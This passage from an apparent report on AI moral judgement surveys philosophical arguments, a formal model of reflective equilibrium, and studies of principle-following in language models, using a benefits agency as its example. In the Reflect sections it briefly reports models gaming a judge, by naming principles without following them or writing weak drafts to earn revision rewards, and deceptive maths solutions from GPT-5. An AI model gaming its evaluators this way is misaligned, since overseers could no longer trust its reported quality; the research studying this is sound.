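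Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues that the weight of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. People listen to someone who has faced a similar choice, speaks seriously and is willing to answer for what they say. A sentence that is profound when a wise person says it can be banal when "printed on a tea towel". On this view, a machine has no moral authority because it has not lived a life that could show it understands what is at stake, and it has no face or voice in which others could recognise sincerity or remorse. Sparrow adds that a machine cannot itself be ethical, because we cannot make sense of the idea that it might be sorry for what it had done.

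One reply is that a good reason remains good whoever points it out. If the app reminded Adam that his father had often put his family before his principles, that fact would still bear on the decision. Sparrow partly agrees. He accepts that a machine could help as a book does, by explaining a theory or a new way to frame the problem, although he thinks such advice often fails to move people. His argument therefore counts against obeying the app but not against consulting it.

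He also claims that nobody can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is. This seems too strong, because people stop listening to a friend whose advice they have repeatedly come to regret, and they could treat an app the same way. They would need to judge the app's advice for themselves afterwards, as they do with a friend's.

The argument also fits a son at a bedside better than a claimant at a benefits office. Quinlivan needed the agency to weigh the relevant facts, give its reasons and answer his challenge, rather than to show wisdom. A reviewer who had never been poor could have done all that. Sparrow's point about responsibility does carry over. If machines cannot be responsible, the designers or users must be, including for situations they did not anticipate. A Nevada referee who signs a ruling drafted by software has made a decision and cannot use the software's role as an excuse.

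### Habit and surprise

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could not originate anything. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that computers surprised him all the time. In *Taking Turing by surprise*, Delacroix (2018) thinks Turing dismissed Lovelace's point too quickly, because some surprises are merely unexpected events, while others make people rethink how they see the world or their place in it, as discovering a foreign culture may do.

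Delacroix argues that moral views have to keep changing, since nobody has a final answer to how people should live together. People often begin to change their views when something jolts them out of a habit. Habits are hard to break because they involve the body as well as the mind. Giving up smoking is painful, and giving up a deeply held moral attitude can be painful or disorienting too. A computer may repeat patterns, but it needs only more processing to abandon them. It therefore has no habits in the human sense and cannot experience the deeper kind of surprise that jolts people out of theirs. Its moral views would change by a different process from ours, and Delacroix expects them to drift away from ours until people could no longer understand the machine. She concludes that we should not want fully autonomous moral machines.

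Computer scientists use "surprise" in a more limited sense. Suppose a program estimates an average from the cases it has seen. With each new case, it moves its estimate towards the new value by 1/n of the difference between them, where n is the number of cases so far, including the new one. The tenth case moves the estimate a tenth of the way, and the ten-thousandth only one ten-thousandth. If the world then changes, the estimate will barely move. Delacroix describes research that corrects a similar fault by always keeping a little uncertainty in the model. For a running average, the designers could stop the fraction from falling below, say, 1/100. The program would then adapt faster, but it would still estimate the same quantity and would not check whether that was the right quantity to estimate.

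Habits can also prevent moral change, as Delacroix acknowledges. Meeting students did not break the Dutch officials' habit of giving women smaller grants because they could supposedly sew their own clothes. A system without such habits might correct an injustice sooner. A different process can also lead to the same result. One person may turn against a cruel practice after reading an argument and another after meeting a victim, and the two can still understand each other. The philosopher Regina Rini has compared future moral machines to teenagers, whose choices may look strange to their parents. Delacroix replies that we would be lucky if the difference were so mild. Neither had evidence, because the machines they discuss did not exist when they wrote.

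Delacroix's remarks on learning from behaviour are more relevant to the systems that agencies use today. Some researchers want machines to work out what people value by observing what they do. Delacroix objects that this would reinforce the status quo, because such a system is likely to miss the significance of isolated acts of courage or civil disobedience. The write-off agency's model has the same weakness. If one reviewer in 20 began to cancel debts because the agency had taken years to reply, the model would probably treat those decisions as errors around the usual pattern, whereas colleagues might ask the reviewer for her reasons.

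Delacroix also fears that people who leave moral questions to machines may lose the ability to think about them. This concern is about the users rather than the machine. She does not measure the effect, but researchers could test for it by comparing officials before and after automation. She suggests designing software that unsettles its users instead of sparing them the effort of moral thought. But an official who processes thousands of files a year may already have stopped being surprised by any of them.

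### Judgement and calculation

In 1971, Hannah Arendt complained that the American officials who planned the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated". They put numbers on risks and returns as though politics obeyed laws like those of physics. Critics of computers have often used this contrast to warn that calculation is replacing human judgement.

But there is a good argument that calculation cannot replace judgement, because it depends on judgement. A calculation turns defined inputs into an output. The arithmetic does not determine what the inputs stand for, why anyone wants the output or what they should do with it. People decide these things by judging what the problem is and what would count as solving it, so every automated decision rests on human judgements, even when no person looks at the case. For example, the write-off agency's 0.15 means "probably ought to repay" only because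 someone decided to treat reviewers' past decisions as the standard of fairness. The same software trained on weather records could output 0.15 as the probability of rain.

Networks that find patterns without labels also depend on human judgement. A program may sort applicants into five groups by itself, but someone chose the data and someone has to say what the groups mean. These judgements become hard to question once the system is running. A reviewer who applies the word "hardship" to an odd case may realise that the office has been using the word too narrowly, while a scoring program just calculates from the definition it was given.

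The argument shows that a computer's answer is not objective merely because no official was involved, but it is much weaker as an argument against automation. Human officials also get their purposes from elsewhere, since parliament decides what a benefit is for and managers write the guidance, yet we do not usually conclude that officials make no decisions. Once people have set the purpose, a machine might carry it out in each case better than they could. Language models further weaken the contrast between officials and machines, because they can suggest what to measure or criticise a definition when asked. People would still have to decide whether to accept the suggestions, but they might have to judge much less often than the argument seems to imply. The argument is a better reason to make the designers' judgements public than to put a person in charge of every case.

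### A decision owed to a person

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system reaches the same conclusions as human experts, but still thinks something would be missing when a court uses it to send a person to prison for life or an insurer uses it to refuse to pay for a potentially life-saving treatment.

Susienka starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which everyone is owed as a human moral agent. She argues that when a decision could transform someone's life, this respect requires another person to take responsibility for it, knowing what it will mean for that life. She calls this bearing the moral weight. A judge who has done it may be troubled by a sentence even if it was correct. An AI system can calculate the sentence but cannot take responsibility for imposing it, so leaving the decision to the system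 denies the defendant recognition, however accurate the result. The failure is worse when the person who would otherwise decide already has duties to the person affected, as judges have to defendants and doctors to patients.

Susienka thinks that the people who hand over such decisions also lose something. Following John Dewey, she argues that citizens flourish by taking an active part in shaping their society. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence may start to ask whether the law is right, which is less likely to happen if a machine passes the sentence. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones. She doubts that having a human sign off on a machine's decision would be enough, since reviewers would feel pressure to agree.

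One of her supporting points is unconvincing. She objects that statistical systems judge people by what happened to others like them, and says we can learn nothing about an individual case from a probability. But doctors and judges also rely on experience of similar cases, and a patient deciding whether to have an operation reasonably wants to know how often it succeeds. The better objection is that these systems may leave out facts about the individual that would change the probability, or that matter for reasons unrelated to prediction.

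The main reply is that human decisions can also fail to respect people. Quinlivan waited five years for a human decision. The head of the Dutch grants department judged students by looking out of the window, which did not give them recognition either. Reviewers at the write-off agency had less than 20 minutes for each request, which left little time for moral judgement. Error rates also matter. If the agency's reviewers wrongly decided 8 per cent of its 100,000 yearly requests and a machine only 5 per cent, insisting on human decisions would give 3,000 more people a wrong answer every year, and it would be hard to justify this to them as respect for their dignity.

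Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be better than a long delay, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer a machine and should be free to choose it. But she argues that even a justified use of AI involves a moral loss, which a government should admit and try to reduce. That seems right for the gravest decisions, but it leaves open how much delay or error is worth accepting to have a human decide. Putting a person in the process is also not enough unless that person has the time to understand the case and the power to decide it differently.

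### What better performance would change

If a system gave good answers in unfamiliar cases, it would hardly matter to the people affected whether anyone could write down its rules. Better performance could therefore defeat the argument from codifiability, at least as an objection to automation, and answer Graff's doubts about learning from examples. Delacroix's prediction that machines would become unintelligible can be tested similarly, because people could see over the years whether they were still able to follow a system's reasons and argue with them. Better performance would not answer her fear of moral laziness, because the better a system became, the less reason people would have to think for themselves.

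Sparrow's and Susienka's arguments would apply even to a system that never made a mistake, so accuracy alone cannot refute them. For the same reason, they do not show that automated decisions would be bad ones. If they are right, people would lose something through automation, but a large enough gain in speed or accuracy could still be worth the loss. The argument that calculation depends on judgement would also apply to such a system, but it is an objection to hiding the designers' choices rather than to automating.

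Performance is difficult to measure, however, because someone has to decide which answers are good, and no test of open-ended judgement can include every consideration that may matter. An examiner who tested a system against the Social Security Administration's regulation in 1989 would have counted refusing Quinlivan as correct.

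## Reflective equilibrium as a step-by-step procedure

When a rule conflicts with someone's judgement about a particular person, as the benefits regulation did in Gary Quinlivan's case, either the rule or the judgement has to change. Philosophers have developed a method for resolving such conflicts, in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about cases to each other until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Because the method consists of steps, a computer can carry out a simplified version of it.

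### The method

Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955 as a way to justify rules of logic. People accept a rule because it fits the particular inferences they accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls later applied the method to ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

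Rawls started from considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. A reviewer who is rushing through a file, or whose bonus depends on recovering money, does not meet these conditions. Rawls also excluded hesitant judgements. Joseph Raz objected that people may well give up such judgements during reflection, but that this is no reason to exclude them beforehand. The judgement most worth keeping could be a harsh reviewer's faint sense that a claimant deserves better.

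The person then looks for principles that fit these judgements and extend to new cases. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, the person changes whichever seems less defensible, checks for new conflicts and repeats the process.

Narrow reflective equilibrium matches principles to the judgements a person already has, with only minor corrections. Rawls preferred wide reflective equilibrium, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. He doubted that anyone could ever finish this. Norman Daniels added that the background theories need some support of their own. For example, a reviewer who thinks former prisoners should always repay might defend this view by saying they are untrustworthy. If her only evidence that they are untrustworthy is her feeling that they should always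 repay, the theory gives her view no further support.

### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a model that a computer can run. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, the negation of each sentence, and a record of which sentences imply which others. A person's position consists of commitments, which are the sentences the person accepts, and a theory, which is a set of sentences that serve as principles. The commitments may contain a contradiction the person has not noticed, but the theory must be consistent.

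The model scores a position on three measures, each with a maximum of 1. N is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations.

- **Account** measures how well the theory fits the commitments: A = 1 − (d/N)². The penalty d goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but the person has not accepted.
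- **Systematicity** rewards a theory that implies a lot from a few principles: S = 1 − ((n − 1)/m)², where n is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
- **Faithfulness** measures how far the person has stayed with the starting commitments: F = 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

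The total score is a weighted sum. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues use

Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F.

The program holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest total. It then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest total. It repeats these two steps, breaking ties at random, and stops when neither step changes anything.

### Four debts

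Suppose a reviewer at the write-off agency is considering four people who would all suffer hardship if they had to repay. She thinks the agency should cancel the debts of Ana and Ben, who made honest mistakes. She would collect from Cora, who lied to get the money, and from Dev, who received the money in prison and had no idea he was not entitled to it.

She begins with the principle "cancel the debt if repayment would cause hardship". The list also contains an amended version, "cancel if repayment would cause hardship, but not if the person lied to get the money", and one sentence about each person. That makes six sentences, so N = 6.

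The original principle contradicts her judgements about Cora and Dev, which adds 2 to the penalty. It also implies two sentences she has not yet accepted, the principle itself and the denial of the amended version, which add 0.6. Account is therefore 1 − (2.6/6)², or 0.812. The amended principle contradicts only her judgement about Dev, so the penalty falls to 1.6 and account rises to 0.929. No other theory she could build from the six sentences gives a higher total. If she listed her four judgements as principles, they would fit almost perfectly, but the total would be only 0.859 because such a list is unsystematic.

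Next, the program holds the amended principle fixed and looks for the best commitments. If the reviewer accepts everything the principle implies, including that the agency should cancel Dev's debt, account rises to 1. Doing so reverses one of her starting commitments, so faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/6)², or 0.972.

| Stage | Principle | Judgement about Dev | A | S | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
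| Start | Cancel for hardship | Collect | 0.812 | 1 | 1 | 0.934 |
| Principle amended | Cancel for hardship, except after a lie | Collect | 0.929 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Judgement given up | Cancel for hardship, except after a lie | Cancel | 1 | 1 | 0.972 | 0.997 |

If the reviewer accepted everything else but still wanted to collect from Dev, the total would be 0.990, so the program removes that judgement. Another round changes nothing, so the process stops. The reviewer has made an exception for lying and dropped what looks like a prejudice against prisoners.

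### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends and that the total score never falls along the way. The process can still end without finding the position with the highest score, because the program changes the theory and the commitments in turn and may miss a better position that it could reach only by changing both at once.

To see how often this happens, the researchers ran the model on a list of seven sentences, starting from 500 random sets of commitments. In 95 per cent of cases, the program reached a position with the highest possible score. Of these positions, 75 per cent were full equilibria, in which the theory implies every commitment and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

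They also worked through four examples in detail. In one, the starting commitments contained a hidden contradiction, and the program dropped the sentence that fitted worst with the rest. In another, two opposed principles fitted the starting commitments equally well, so the program chose between them at random.

These results are encouraging for a small model, but they may not carry over to larger ones. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants under a much wider range of conditions. They found that the results depended heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and they drew no general conclusion about how well any variant performs.

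### Where people start

The reviewer gave up her judgement about Dev partly because of which principles were on the list. Suppose the list had also contained "cancel for hardship, but not if the person lied or was in prison". This principle fits all four of her starting judgements, so the program would have chosen it, added its implications to her commitments and stopped with a perfect score of 1, leaving her prejudice in place with a principle to support it.

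Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that people's confidence in their starting judgements is no evidence that those judgements are credible. If they are not credible, reflective equilibrium may produce a consistent set of mistakes. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath develop the objection with the example of someone whose considered judgement is that morality requires killing people at random. Nothing in the usual account of the method excludes that judgement.

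Defenders reply that this is mainly a problem for narrow equilibrium. In the wide version, the reviewer would have to ask why prison should matter, and Daniels's requirement would stop her from restating the same feeling as her answer. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, propose that people include theories about when intuition, memory and testimony are reliable, and use them to decide which judgements to reject. A reviewer who learned that the order of the files had affected her verdicts could then correct for it. This may be hard to do, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which reflection did not make professional philosophers less vulnerable to such effects.

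Peter Singer complains that a method which absorbs every criticism in this way is "close to vacuous". Thomas Scanlon largely accepts the charge but points out that the method still rules out declaring a class of judgements justified, or inadmissible, before the reflection begins. Beisbart and Brun add that a general theory of justification need not specify which intuitions to trust. That is a fair defence of a philosophical theory, but an agency that adopted the method would still have to find out which of its reviewers' judgements were prejudices.

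It could at least begin with more people's judgements. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, for example, interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. If the agency did the same with former prisoners, some of them would object early to the judgement about Dev.

The model also treats all starting commitments as equally firm. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example with three commitments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and nobody may push a man in front of the trolley to save five. The model selects the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing another, and drops the judgement that the bystander may divert the trolley.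 Someone surer of that judgement than of anything else would want a different result. Beisbart and colleagues say they could easily add weights for how firmly a person holds each commitment, but left them out to keep the model simple.

### More than one equilibrium

Freivogel used the model to test whether people who start from different judgements come to agree. He generated 13,000 sets of logical relations between seven sentences and gave each one two random sets of starting commitments, making 26,000 runs. About half the runs, 13,621, reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these reached only one. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, but only 648 of these pairs, or 27 per cent, arrived at the same one.

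The process brought people's positions closer together. Only 7 per cent of the paired starting positions were compatible, meaning that someone could accept both without contradiction, compared with 31 per cent of the paired results. When Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting positions on each of 30 further sets of relations, typically about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, and these reached only about 22 different equilibria. Yet in all 30 sets, each sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another, so a person with sufficiently unusual starting judgements could end up on either side of any question.

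In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model of a whole community and came to a more pessimistic conclusion. Every member reached an equilibrium, but it was "surprisingly difficult" for the community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

Scanlon replies that finding a disagreement is a reason to keep reflecting. Each person should look for where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better choice there. If neither can find a mistake, both views may be justified. Freivogel makes a similar reply and notes that the people in his simulations could not respond to one another, so the results may underestimate how far real discussion would bring people's views together.

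Philosophers can reasonably accept several justified views, but an agency has to choose one rule for everyone, and reflective equilibrium alone cannot determine which.

### The weights are value choices

In the four-debts example, the reviewer changed her mind about Dev because account had a weight of 0.35 and faithfulness only 0.10. If the weights were swapped, the program would still amend the principle, but it would keep her judgement about Dev. She would finish with a commitment to collect his debt and a principle that requires the agency to cancel it.

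Critics have often called reflective equilibrium too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on how much weight faithfulness is given, which neither critics nor defenders had specified. They consider three ways to set the weights: fixing them as part of the method, varying them by topic, or letting each person choose. Letting each person choose covers more of the ways people actually change their minds, but the method then gives little specific advice.

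Freivogel chose different weights, 0.55 for account and 0.35 for systematicity, after searching for a combination that would often lead to full equilibria. This is a reasonable way to choose weights for studying the model, but it does not show that a person ought to use them. Giving weight to systematicity also favours generalists over particularists, because a particularist who judged every case separately and adopted no principles would score zero on that measure. Some philosophers therefore defend a version of the method without principles, in which a person only has to bring their judgements into line with one another.

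The model counts principles but ignores their complexity, so a rule with ten exceptions counts as equally simple as a rule with none. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving overly complicated principles off the list. Someone would then have to decide which exceptions are too complicated, and in the reviewer's case that decision could determine whether the exception for prisoners was available.

The weights are like the cost ratio behind a threshold, in that a person has to choose them before the calculation can apply them. Writing them down has the same advantage. Dev can't argue much with a reviewer who says that she considered everything and still would not help him, but if she wrote down her weights, he could ask why faithfulness to her first impressions counts for so much.

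### Considerations that nobody listed

Suppose Cora now explains that a violent partner forced her to lie. Anyone who believed her would probably want to reconsider the exception for lying. The program would return the same answer, because none of its six sentences is about coercion. Beisbart and colleagues fix the sentences and the logical relations between them at the start, and the process can change only which sentences the person accepts.

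This is a serious limitation if moral judgement is open-ended. The model can revise a principle in light of a judgement, but it cannot detect that the list omits something, as Quinlivan's appeal showed the regulation did.

A defender can reply that the restriction belongs to the model rather than the method. Wide reflective equilibrium requires people to look for new arguments, and thought experiments often suggest principles that nobody had considered. Beisbart and colleagues also present their model as a simplified demonstration that the idea can be spelled out consistently, rather than as a way to make decisions.

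Before a programmer could add a sentence about coercion and run the model again, someone would have to notice that coercion matters and decide what follows from it, which is most of the moral reasoning. The calculation also grows quickly. A person can accept a sentence, reject it or take no view, so each new sentence triples the number of possible sets of commitments. Seven sentences allow 2,187 sets. Freivogel estimates that a realistic philosophical example would need more than 100 sentences, and 100 already allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sets. Beisbart and colleagues suggest changing at most one commitment at a time, which would make each step much easier to compute but would not supply any missing sentences.

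### Coherence in language models

Language models relax this restriction because they can answer in their own words. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for improving a model's answers after training, and connects it to reflective equilibrium. The method looks for a coherent set of answers to many questions, without separating principles from judgements about cases. Other writers have compared the training itself to reflective equilibrium.

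They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability according to a chosen language model:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

For example, suppose that 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The rest split evenly between mustard and other sauces on burgers, and between ketchup and other sauces on chips. Mustard is then more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on chips, each at 35 per cent. But only 17.5 per cent of people choose mustard with ketchup, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers.

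No computer could check every combination of long answers, so the program picks a question at random, generates a new answer to it given all the other answers, and repeats. Debate between two copies of a model is a special case with two questions, why a claim is right and why it is wrong. Each side keeps revising its argument in response to the other.

Qiu and colleagues consider a system that has a limited number of known correct answers and chooses its answers by how many of these it gets right, minus a penalty for low coherence. They prove that the system will very probably reach a certain minimum accuracy, and that this minimum is highest when the language model used to measure coherence is as close as possible to the source of the correct answers. They point out that a higher guaranteed minimum does not make the method better in typical cases, and they did not compare it with rival methods.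 In practice, people often maximise coherence alone, without the known answers. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this works equally well under certain conditions.

They tested the method on school arithmetic problems, using a small model with one billion parameters. Over 40 rounds, its accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent on average. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9 per cent, but knowing when to stop would require the correct answers. Accuracy on separate problems rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

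In another test, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems, as well as wrong but convincing ones when told to. An even smaller model rated the deceptive solutions more probable when it scored them individually. But when the researchers measured how well groups of about five related solutions supported one another, the honest ones scored higher. This suggests that comparing cases can expose errors that are hard to see one case at a time.

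A third experiment shows that a model's answers can become more coherent with one another without becoming better explanations. The researchers repeatedly regenerated a model's answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, in a set-up they admit was lightly cherry-picked. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation".

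None of these tests involved moral judgement, and it is unclear what accuracy would mean if they had. An arithmetic problem has a correct answer that someone can check. But for Dev's debt, the agency would have to supply the "correct" answers itself, perhaps from past decisions, and the theorem would then guarantee a minimum level of agreement with past reviewers.

Qiu and colleagues accept that the method can settle on answers that are coherent but false if the language model does not already favour the truth. They argue that what a model learns in training makes this less likely, because most false theories conflict with some of it. This argument is more convincing for factual claims than for moral ones. A false claim about chemistry will conflict with many observations, but a prejudice that most writers shared may fit well with everything else they wrote.

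They also suggest that people recognised that slavery was wrong by noticing that it conflicted with universal human rights. But defenders of slavery could remove the conflict by denying that enslaved people had those rights. Coherence required them to give up either slavery or the universality of rights, and the choice depended on which they were more willing to abandon.

Qiu and colleagues propose that people who want good values rather than true answers measure coherence with a model that has already learned those values. The method could then make its answers more consistent with them, but developers would have to choose the values first.

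## What language models do when they reason about moral cases

Developers who want a language model to follow particular values usually write them down as principles. They can train the model on these principles or include them in the instructions it receives with each request. Researchers have studied how well models' answers follow such principles, and how models reason about moral cases when they are given none.

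### How a model comes to apply principles

A language model first learns to continue text written by people, which includes insults and mistakes as well as moral arguments, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and the model is trained to produce answers that the program predicts people will prefer. Nobody has to state a principle, so it is hard to say which values the model has learned.

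Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, starts from a written list of principles called a constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. An AI judge then compares further pairs of answers by the same principles, in place of human raters. An agency that later wanted different principles would have to repeat the training, which is expensive. Many organisations instead put their own rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request.

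Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which can change the answer. If a model writes that a claimant reported an overpayment immediately, those words become part of the text it uses to generate its decision.

### Checking a draft against the principles

A model with a dozen principles in its system prompt may still overlook some of them. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks the model's draft against its principles and needs no extra training. In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect their family. The model has four principles: consider different cultural perspectives, stay within the limits of an AI assistant's role, ask for missing context, and be concise.

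1. The model drafts an answer with all four principles in its instructions. The draft explains that laws vary and that licensed dealers sell guns in the United States.
2. The model rates its own draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. It gives 2 for perspectives, 4 for its role, 3 for context and 4 for concision. If no rating were below 3, the process would stop here.
3. The model writes a critique of the draft, which in this case ignores the fact that communities see gun ownership differently.
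4. The model rewrites the answer and adds a passage about these attitudes.

The critique comes before the revision so that it can shape the new answer rather than justify it afterwards.

Bell and colleagues tested the method on three models, using 500 prompts from each of two collections made up mostly of prompts meant to provoke bad answers. They wrote 12 principles for one collection and 10 for the other, including some deliberately unusual ones, such as requiring a historical parallel from outside the West. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, rated every answer on every principle. The table shows the percentage of ratings that were 1 or 2, which the researchers counted as violations.

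| Model | 12 principles, draft | 12 principles, final | 10 principles, draft | 10 principles, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

For GPT-4.1-Mini with 12 principles, violations in 500 answers fell from 463 to 207. Its average rating rose only from 4.55 to 4.65, so the average reflects little of the improvement. The method used about five times as much text as a single answer.

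Fifty human participants agreed with the judge model about violations 81 to 89 per cent of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with one another. Using one model to mark another's work is still risky, and the researchers suspect that the judge favours answers that mention each principle by name. They also found that training a model on the revised answers could make it worse at the full procedure, possibly because it had learned to name the principles without following them and so passed its own check.

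### Training a model to revise

In November 2026 the same group published *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which builds this routine into the model itself through two phases of training. In the first phase, the model learns from examples in which it wrote the draft and GPT-4.1 decided whether to revise it, then wrote any critique and revision. Each example uses 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125, so the model has to learn to work with whatever list it receives.

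The second phase uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts and training favours those that earn a higher score. A judge model compares each revised answer with its draft and rewards improvement. The model could exploit this by writing a bad draft and then fixing it. To prevent that, the judge also compares the draft with one from the untrained model, and the score drops if the new draft is worse.

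The researchers trained five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 16 principles that had not appeared in training. Claude Opus 4.8, the judge, preferred their answers to those of the untrained models with the same system prompt in 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons, and to those of the earlier Reflect routine in 66.8 to 86.9 per cent. The trained models' win rate against the system prompt was lower on principles from finance, ranging from 51.5 per cent, hardly better than chance, to 82.4 per cent. Human annotators also preferred the trained models, in 85 per cent of their comparisons, compared with 91 per cent for the judge.

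The trained models gained partly because they revised more often, rewriting over 90 per cent of their drafts. In cases where both methods revised, one model still won 83 per cent of comparisons, but two others won only 55 and 59 per cent, too close to half to rule out chance.

The training also changed how the models refused requests. About 91 per cent of refusals explained which principle was at stake, compared with 81 per cent for the untrained models given only the system prompt. Such an explanation gives the user something specific to dispute. The share of refusals that offered an alternative rose from 66 to 91 per cent.

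### Revision in one direction

Both methods revise the answer to fit the principles but do not revise the principles themselves. Suppose an agency used the Social Security Administration's original list of three unfair situations as its constitution, and the first draft proposed cancelling Gary Quinlivan's debt because he had left prison with nothing. The model would give the draft a low rating, with the explanation that financial circumstances do not count, and revise it to refuse him. A method that worked better would replace the right answer with this refusal more reliably.

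Bell and colleagues acknowledge that Reflect may miss ethical concerns that the constitution does not state well. A model's earlier training gives some protection against terrible principles. When Bell and colleagues replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a constitution, the model became more combative but still did not comply with the truly harmful requests. This protection would not help Quinlivan, because a benefits rule that is slightly too narrow does not look like an instruction to do harm.

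*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) compares language model training with wide reflective equilibrium. Brophy likens the raw training text to people's first moral reactions, and the raters' choices to considered judgements. In his comparison, the model's resulting habits correspond to moral principles, and the constitution serves mainly as a background theory. Repeated rounds of feedback resemble the way a philosopher moves back and forth between judgements, principles and theories. Brophy thinks developers have arrived at a similar procedure without meaning to.

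The resemblance is incomplete because the constitution usually stays fixed in current practice. A model may interpret a principle generously, much as a court can reinterpret a constitution it cannot amend, but the principle does not change when it gives a bad answer. Brophy also points out that the model's designers do the real reflecting, and that companies want acceptable behaviour, whereas philosophers use the method to find justified beliefs.

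The Reflect-Reasoning model chooses between keeping and revising its draft. Two-way revision could be added by giving it a third option, to keep the draft and report that a principle seems wrong for this case. Someone with the authority to amend the principle would then decide whether to do so, a step similar to the switch from adjusting commitments to adjusting the theory in the formal model of reflective equilibrium. If the write-off agency's system reported 1 per cent of its 100,000 requests, and each report took 20 minutes to read, reading them all would take about 333 hours, or a fifth of one reviewer's year.

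Brophy's own suggestions, which he calls preliminary, are that developers could prompt a model to revisit its past judgements as new cases arrive, or have several models with different ethical outlooks debate a case. When the principles are in the prompt, people can already change one and rerun old cases without retraining the model, though they still have to notice that the principle is wrong.

### From verdicts to reasons

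Early researchers mostly asked whether a model could predict what people would say. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two landmarks, the ETHICS benchmark (2020) and Delphi (2021). ETHICS tested models on moral judgements. Delphi was a system that answered moral questions in ways many people found intuitive, and it handled small changes of context better than the models in the ETHICS study.

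A model can predict a moral verdict without having good reasons for it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) imagine a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would not be good at mathematics, because it would repeat common mistakes such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. The paper also cites a 2022 study that reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording the cases without changing their moral content.

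Most tests still focused on verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluated the moral abilities of language models between 2020 and mid-2025. All but one asked for verdicts, while 33 asked for justifications. Fifty-two compared the model's judgements with a reference standard, such as a survey or an expert's opinion. Only 10 examined whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from that standard, although reasonable people often disagree about moral questions.

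Another gap Snoswell and colleagues found is that almost every paper gave the model a tidy description in which the morally relevant facts already stood out. By their count, only one paper supplied a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could detect when it needed more information. A benefits file is more like the raw stream. An agency's five-year delay in replying, for example, may appear only as two dates on different pages.

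### Finding the relevant facts

Kilov and colleagues tested how language models handle cases whose moral features are not obvious. They first gave six models 12 published cases, such as one about a doctor with enough medicine for only one of two patients. The models had to identify the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information they would need. Members of the public answered the same questions, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs without a reference verdict.

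The models did at least as well as the human respondents on all five tasks. GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

For a second experiment, the researchers drew 12 new cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. They also recruited professional philosophers. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than the lay respondents at finding the relevant features. The philosophers did no better than the lay respondents on any task.

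The researchers report the differences as log-odds, which are easier to judge as probabilities. If d is the difference between two respondents' estimated skill, the chance that an assessor prefers the first one's answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

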